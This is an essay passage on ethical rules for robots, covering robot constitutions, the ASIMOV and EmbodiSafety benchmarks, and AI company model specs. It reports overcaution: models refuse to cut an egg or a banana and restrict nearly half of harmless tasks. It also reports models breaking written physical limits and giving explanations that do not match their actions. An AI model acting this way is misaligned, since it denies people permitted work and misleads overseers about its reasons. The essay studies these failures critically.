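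Sparrow contrasts Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who leaves a noisy engine to a good mechanic. Neither Brian nor Charles is being foolish. Anyone competent could do Brian's sum for him, but nobody can make Adam's decision for him. Any remorse Adam later feels will be for what he did, not for what the app suggested. Sparrow adds that moral advice carries weight partly because of the life of the person who gives it, and that a machine has no such life. He also cannot imagine a machine feeling remorse.

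Sparrow is right that Adam shouldn't sleep easily, but the fault seems to lie in how Adam used the app. If he had read its arguments, tested them against what he knew of his father and then decided, he would have used it as people use a good book. Sparrow accepts that anyone may offer this kind of theoretical advice, though he thinks it often fails to move us.

His argument also doesn't apply to most of a robot's behaviour. He accepts that designers can build machines that do better or worse at goals people have set. His view implies that the ethics belongs to the designers and users, who are responsible for whatever the robot does, including in situations they couldn't anticipate. He thinks this responsibility may be a strong reason not to use the machine when the stakes are high enough.

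### What a perfect answer would cost

Even if we could write down a complete moral theory, a machine would still have to work out what the theory required. Stenseke (2023) argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that this is often impossible in practice.

He explains why with a salad bar. You could take every ingredient that you rate above 5 out of 10. With 30 ingredients that takes 30 quick checks, but you may end up with sun-dried tomatoes on pineapple, because things that taste good separately can be horrible together. To be sure of the best salad, you would have to consider every combination. There are 2³⁰ − 1 of them, or 1,073,741,823, and at one a second that takes 34 years. Faster machines help less than one might expect. At a billion salads a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which is the figure for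 one salad a second.)

The number of possible plans grows in the same way. Winfield's wheeled robot could simulate about 30 possible moves every half-second. Considering every sequence of five such moves would have meant simulating 30⁵, or 24.3 million, sequences. Even if each sequence took no longer to simulate than a single move, the robot would have needed nearly five days to choose, and its neighbour was only a few seconds from the hole.

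Stenseke finds similar obstacles in theories based on consequences, duties and virtues, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results concern machines that must find the best answer every time, which people can't do either. People settle for answers that are good enough, and so can robots. If anything, this supports the defenders of rules against Smart, because a person using a crude rule like "Take everything above 5" will finish choosing sooner than someone looking for the best option.

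### Where written rules might be enough

Graff thinks machines with written rules could still work in limited areas, if designers can list nearly everything that might matter there and say without exceptions how it matters. He expects this to be easier in public decisions than in private ones, because we want officials to ignore personal ties. His best example is triage after a disaster, when there are too many patients for the staff and equipment. Most countries already give medical teams checklists or decision trees for this, partly so that nobody's survival depends on one doctor's moral views.

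Public decisions aren't always suited to rules, though. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded the money back. Most had only made innocent administrative mistakes. Graff cites politicians and journalists who said this happened partly because officials had to rely on checklists and algorithms, with too little freedom to look at each family's case. It is hard to write a general rule that distinguishes fraud from honest mistakes.

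A fixed rule may work well when a care home robot has to choose which of two alarms to answer first, because that choice is close to triage. Deciding whether to go in to a woman whose sister has died is different, and the robot doesn't need to make that decision. It can tell a nurse that she hasn't answered the door.

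## Does it help to write the rules in ordinary language and let an AI model read them?

In 2009, roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English, and "how the heck do you program that?" *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) cites the remark to show how much has changed. An AI model trained on text and pictures can process English directly, so engineers can give it a robot constitution written in plain English.

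If the model interprets "tell the family if they are appropriately concerned" roughly as a tactful nurse would, nobody has to write further rules for recognising appropriate concern. The model might then supply the judgement that a mechanical program lacks.

### How the check works

Sermanet's team at Google DeepMind checks each instruction before the robot carries it out. A program sends an AI model one message with five parts:

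1. the constitution, as a numbered list of rules
2. a picture of what the robot's camera sees
3. a sentence or two of context, such as "you are a robot chef" preparing a meal for a waiting customer
4. the proposed instruction
5. the question whether the instruction directly violates the constitution

The model answers true or false, gives a reason, cites a rule and suggests a correction. In one test the instruction was to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's main models, answered that this broke a rule about hazards and that the robot should turn off the stove first. This didn't require anyone to write a causal model of stoves, which HERA would have needed.

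Sermanet and colleagues propose running the check on a separate model between the robot's planner and its motors, but they did not build the complete system.

The check covers only the wording of an instruction, so it can miss dangers in how the robot carries it out. "Take the heart tablets to the resident" breaks no sensible rule, but the robot could still drive too fast or swerve at the wrong moment in the care-home corridor. Although a constitution can screen tasks and plans, the robot also needs a fast controller that brakes for the child.

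### Rules from doctored photographs

AI models wrote most of the constitutions in the study. The process starts with ordinary pictures taken in homes and offices by cameras on robots and on people's heads. A model suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The model then generates several contexts for the new picture and, for each one, writes good, bad and neutral instructions, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones.

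The example of a chainsaw on a dining table led to the rule that a robot should never point a running chainsaw at a living being. It also led to different answers for two contexts. A demolition robot may pick up the chainsaw to cut through a table leg, but a robot butler clearing away the dinner should put it somewhere safe.

The researchers ran a similar process on reports from American emergency departments, but they used these reports for test questions. The robot constitutions they tested came from pictures alone.

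This produces thousands of rules, many of which overlap, so another program merges them by going through them one at a time and keeping only those that add something new and raise no ethical problem. Some odd rules still get through, such as "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". A care-home robot that obeyed this rule could never deliver anything to a closed room. Sermanet and colleagues reasonably reply that some hospitals might want such a rule and that people can delete it, though someone has to find it first.

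In the last stage, automatic amendment, a model invents a case in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle it, and repeats until it finds no more cases or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the model amended it to allow for minimising harm.

The Andersons' GenEth also improved its principles by looking for cases where they gave the wrong answer, but an ethicist decided the right answer. Here, a model generates both the case and the amendment to the rule, and a model later applies the amended rule.

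The amendments also tend to become vague. One test constitution simply told the robot to do what it thought it should do. After ten rounds of amendment, this rule had grown into a long paragraph about choosing whatever best balances all duties and consequences, but it still left the robot to decide how to balance them.

### What the scores measure

To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark. It contains almost three million machine-written instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as undesirable or not. Of these labels, 789 concern the doctored pictures, 163 concern the injury reports, and 188 concern dilemmas, mostly from science fiction. "Undesirable" is broader than "unsafe", since it also covers things people would merely dislike. A constitution's score is the share of the model's answers that match people's labels.

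These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro without adversarial prompting:

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "There are no rules to follow" | 30 | 64.8% |
| None | 0 | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% |
| "Do no harm" | 12 | 86.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% |
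| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% |
| Do what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% |

In the first row, the model has no rules to apply, so it should let every instruction through. About two thirds of the instructions in the published examples are harmless, so letting everything through would score roughly 65%. This suggests comparing the other scores with 65% rather than 50%.

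The figures don't show that Asimov's laws helped. The laws scored 1.5 points higher than no constitution, a difference of about 17 of the 1,140 labels, and the comparison was uneven. When there was no constitution, the researchers had to ask the model whether the instruction was undesirable, which they consider a more ambiguous question.

The researchers rank the constitution with 128 generated rules highest, based on an average that also includes tests with adversarial prompting. In ordinary use it beat Asimov's laws by 2.6 points, or about 30 labels. But it was the best of 339 constitutions scored on the same test, so part of its lead is probably luck. The researchers also want people to review every constitution before a robot uses it, and few care-home managers would read all of this one, which is as long as a short novel.

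The three-word rule "Do no harm" did nearly as well. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a rule with so little information may score well mainly because the underlying model already agrees with people.

Amending the rules had mixed effects. It raised the score of the 32 generated rules by 7.6 points and lowered that of Asimov's laws by 3.6. The score of the 128 rules fell from 85.6% to 80.6% after one round and recovered only later. One likely reason is that each exception gives the model another way to excuse an action, which helps when a rule is too strict but makes results worse when the original rule was already right.

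On the injury questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's agreement fell from 89.7% to 87.6% with Asimov's laws, while that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 90.6% to 92.0%. On 163 labels, each change amounts to only a few answers, but there is no reason to expect the same text to affect every model the same way.

### The banana and the egg

The researchers also tested the check live in video calls. Someone pointed a camera at a table and gave instructions, such as telling the model to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the board. When the tool was a knife, the model found a violation of rule 29, about not harming living things, if the board held a hand, but allowed the cut if it held a banana.

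Another time, it rejected cutting the banana because it classed the banana as fragile, and rule 35 protected fragile items. The researchers call this a lack of common sense. It is also an example of the problem Lon Fuller raised with his memorial truck. A banana bruises easily, so "fragile" arguably fits. But the rule is meant to stop robots from damaging things people want whole, and someone slicing a banana doesn't want it whole.

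The model also refused to allow an egg to be cut, because it classed the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues call this a moral judgement on which people disagree, rather than an error, since some people think it wrong to use animals for food. But whether using animals for food is wrong is a separate question from whether an egg is alive. Most eggs in shops are unfertilised and could never become chicks, and a vegan can object to how farmers treat hens without believing that the egg is alive.

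Read literally, rule 29 also forbids a robot to cut lettuce or disinfect a bathroom, because lettuce and bacteria are alive. Nobody who approved the rule meant to protect bacteria, so the model has to decide which living things count. It also has to decide what counts as harm, since cutting a plant back can be good for it. The definitions of harm discussed earlier would not settle this, because they all assume that we already know whose interests matter. The rule doesn't specify either decision, so the model has to make both every time it applies the rule.

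### Would a modern AI do better than HAL 9000?

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), by three of the same researchers, takes its questions from fiction. They used a model to recall the key decisions that machines make in 824 works, mostly films, television and novels, and to invent alternative choices. People labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions. The model matched their labels 79.4% of the time without a constitution and 95.8% with one. The fictional machines' decisions matched people's views only 21.2% of the time.

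The last figure reflects the needs of plots more than the behaviour of machines, because a computer that behaves sensibly usually gives a story little plot. The test is also easy, because the researchers kept only labels on which people had reached a consensus, and many of the choices are stark. In one, a defence computer has concluded that its creators threaten world stability, and it can either launch a nuclear strike or try talking to them.

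The constitution made a bigger difference here, about 43 answers, than on the ASIMOV benchmark. The questions describe the model as a machine with a fixed purpose, such as making paperclips, and a constitution may help by giving it a reason to abandon that purpose. But everyone agrees on the cases in this test, so it can't show how a model handles a disputed one like the egg.

To assemble a typical constitution of 128 rules, the project's merging program rejected 1,446 candidates as duplicates and 579 as ethically doubtful.

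### Newer models and harder tests

All those results come from models that their makers have since replaced. Later tests are harder and use newer models, but they mostly examine the judgement that a constitution relies on rather than the constitution itself.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version of the ASIMOV benchmark. In one case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the robot could tell her at once. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at picking the most likely injury from four choices. They did worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%.

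The models also did worse with videos than with text. When asked to identify the last moment when a robot could still prevent an accident, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of three quarters of a second. In the care-home corridor, the child and the robot approach each other at 4 metres per second, so in that time they would close 3 of the 5 metres between them.

The most worrying results concern written limits, the nearest thing in this benchmark to a constitution. The researchers gave each model a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked it to point to the objects the robot could handle in a picture. Every model broke the rule in at least 38.6% of cases, and the worst did so in 75%.

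One robot model was told that its gripper must not touch anything hot from friction. It correctly worked out that it should avoid a smoking rope, but it misread the request as asking for objects that broke the rule, and pointed at the rope. After training on 200 examples of checking each object in turn, the model avoided this mistake and broke the limits less often than any of the other models.

A robot also has more options than obeying or refusing. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, distinguish six responses. The examples in the last column are invented:

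| Response | When it is right | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed | The task is safe as it stands | Carry sheets down an empty corridor |
| Refuse | The goal itself is harmful | Lock a resident in her room as a punishment |
| Clarify | Something important is missing | Bring "the tablets" when there are two boxes |
| Constrain | The task is fine with precautions | Carry hot coffee, but with a lid on |
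| Recover | Something went wrong and the robot can put it right | Pick up a towel it dropped |
| Escalate | Only a person can handle it safely | Call a nurse to a man who has fallen and can't move |

The benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single picture and 540 with a series of pictures. To succeed, a model has to choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single pictures and 61.5% on series, and GPT-6 Astra was close behind.

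Claude chose the right response in 72.6% of the single-picture tasks, leaving aside the other two requirements. The official answers are debatable, but not enough to explain Claude's error rate. When three more experts labelled a sample of these tasks, their majority view matched the official answer 94% of the time.

Cui and colleagues found that the best models err mostly towards caution. Claude never agreed to a task it should have refused, and it went straight ahead in fewer than 5% of the tasks that needed some restriction. But it restricted 49.2% of the single-picture tasks that were safe to carry out as they stood, and 42.1% of the safe series. It handed a person 22.2% of the mishaps it could have fixed itself, and failed to call a person in about 9% of the cases that needed one.

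Training made one of these errors worse. After the researchers trained a small model on 40,000 further examples, its overall score rose and it stopped trying to fix problems that needed a person. But the share of fixable mishaps that it passed to people rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. If ten care-home robots each had five fixable mishaps a day, nurses would get about 11 needless calls a day at Claude's rate and about 28 at the trained model's rate.

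These tasks use computer-generated video, so they don't show how often real robots would make mistakes, but they do suggest that a model's caution is uneven. If a robot in a care home restricted almost half of all harmless requests, the staff would soon start to ignore it.

Another approach uses the model to choose rules while the robot operates. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a system in which a model determines what safety requires in each scene, because a crowded hallway calls for different behaviour from an empty one. The system turns each rule into an area on the floor and uses a mathematical condition called a control barrier function to keep the robot within safe areas.

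In a simple version of such a condition, the robot may approach a forbidden area no faster than *kh*, where *h* is its distance from the edge and *k* is a constant. If *k* is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, at up to half a metre per second from half a metre away, and not at all once it reaches the edge.

In simulation and on real robots, the system outperformed earlier methods that did not reason about context. Its probabilistic guarantees allow for errors in perception. This division of labour helps because the model never has to react in a split second, but the controller can enforce only the rules that the model picks.

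### Rules for general-purpose AI models

Companies that make general-purpose AI models have also had to choose between fixed rules and judgement. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly favours judgement. Anthropic grants that fixed rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, but it objects that rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee.

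It therefore keeps a short list of fixed rules, called "hard constraints", for cases where mistakes would be very harmful, where the model's judgement may be unreliable, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate it. One forbids the model from giving serious help to anyone trying to make weapons that could cause mass casualties.

Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject, even when this doesn't help them, Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. This is a conjecture, but the failure would resemble that of the overcautious model that Cui and colleagues trained.

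OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who gives an instruction. OpenAI's top-level rules come first, and nobody can override them. Instructions from businesses that build products on the model come next, followed by those from users, and then by defaults, which the others can change. The model still has to use judgement within this order, because OpenAI wants it to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter.

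Both companies resolve conflicts between their firmest rules by having the model do nothing. Anthropic says Claude can always satisfy every hard constraint by refusing, because the constraints limit only what Claude does and never require it to prevent harm by others. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction if two top-level rules conflict.

Stopping lets a chatbot avoid two of the First Law's problems, the clause about inaction and the conflicts within the Law. A robot can't rely on this, because stopping isn't always safe.

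### Whose standards does the robot follow?

An optimist would say that the model supplies the judgement written rules have always needed. Sermanet and colleagues take roughly this view, accepting that no constitution can cover everything and that whatever reads it must have common sense. The examples of the chainsaw and the hand on the chopping board support them, because the model handled both as a sensible person would, though no designer had listed either case.

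Writing the rules in ordinary language may only move the hard questions into a model whose standards nobody wrote down. "Do no harm" can match a constitution of almost 300,000 characters only if most of the answers come from the model's existing standards. The researchers found further evidence of this when they reversed the model's sense of good and bad, because the short rule about doing what a good person would do then lost far more agreement than the longest constitutions did. A reader's values change the meaning of "be good" much more than they change the meaning of a rule against leaving a fenced area.

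Those standards come from training text, from the people who rated the model's answers during training, and from documents such as Anthropic's constitution, which the model also has to interpret, so the regress of rules arises again. They may include the unequal valuations of lives that researchers found in GPT-4o. They can also change if the maker replaces the model, even if the robot's constitution stays the same.

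Both readings seem right, but about different cases. Nearly everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't cut a hand or give a baby a whole blueberry, so it hardly matters that the model's reasons are unwritten. In disputed cases it matters a good deal, because the written constitution makes it look as if the people who approved it decided those cases. For example, a kitchen manager who signs a rule about living things has probably never considered whether it covers eggs.

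Staff should therefore review the model's verdicts as well as its rules. Each verdict cites a rule and a reason, so staff can read a week's refusals and correct the ones they disagree with. But Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot may give a sound explanation and then act against it, or do the right thing for the wrong reason, so staff can't rely on the stated reasons alone.

Staff can test a model's stated reason by changing the scene. If the model blocks the robot from cutting a banana, and the stated reason is that bananas are fragile, staff can put a crusty loaf on the board instead. If the model still blocks the cut, fragility wasn't the reason.
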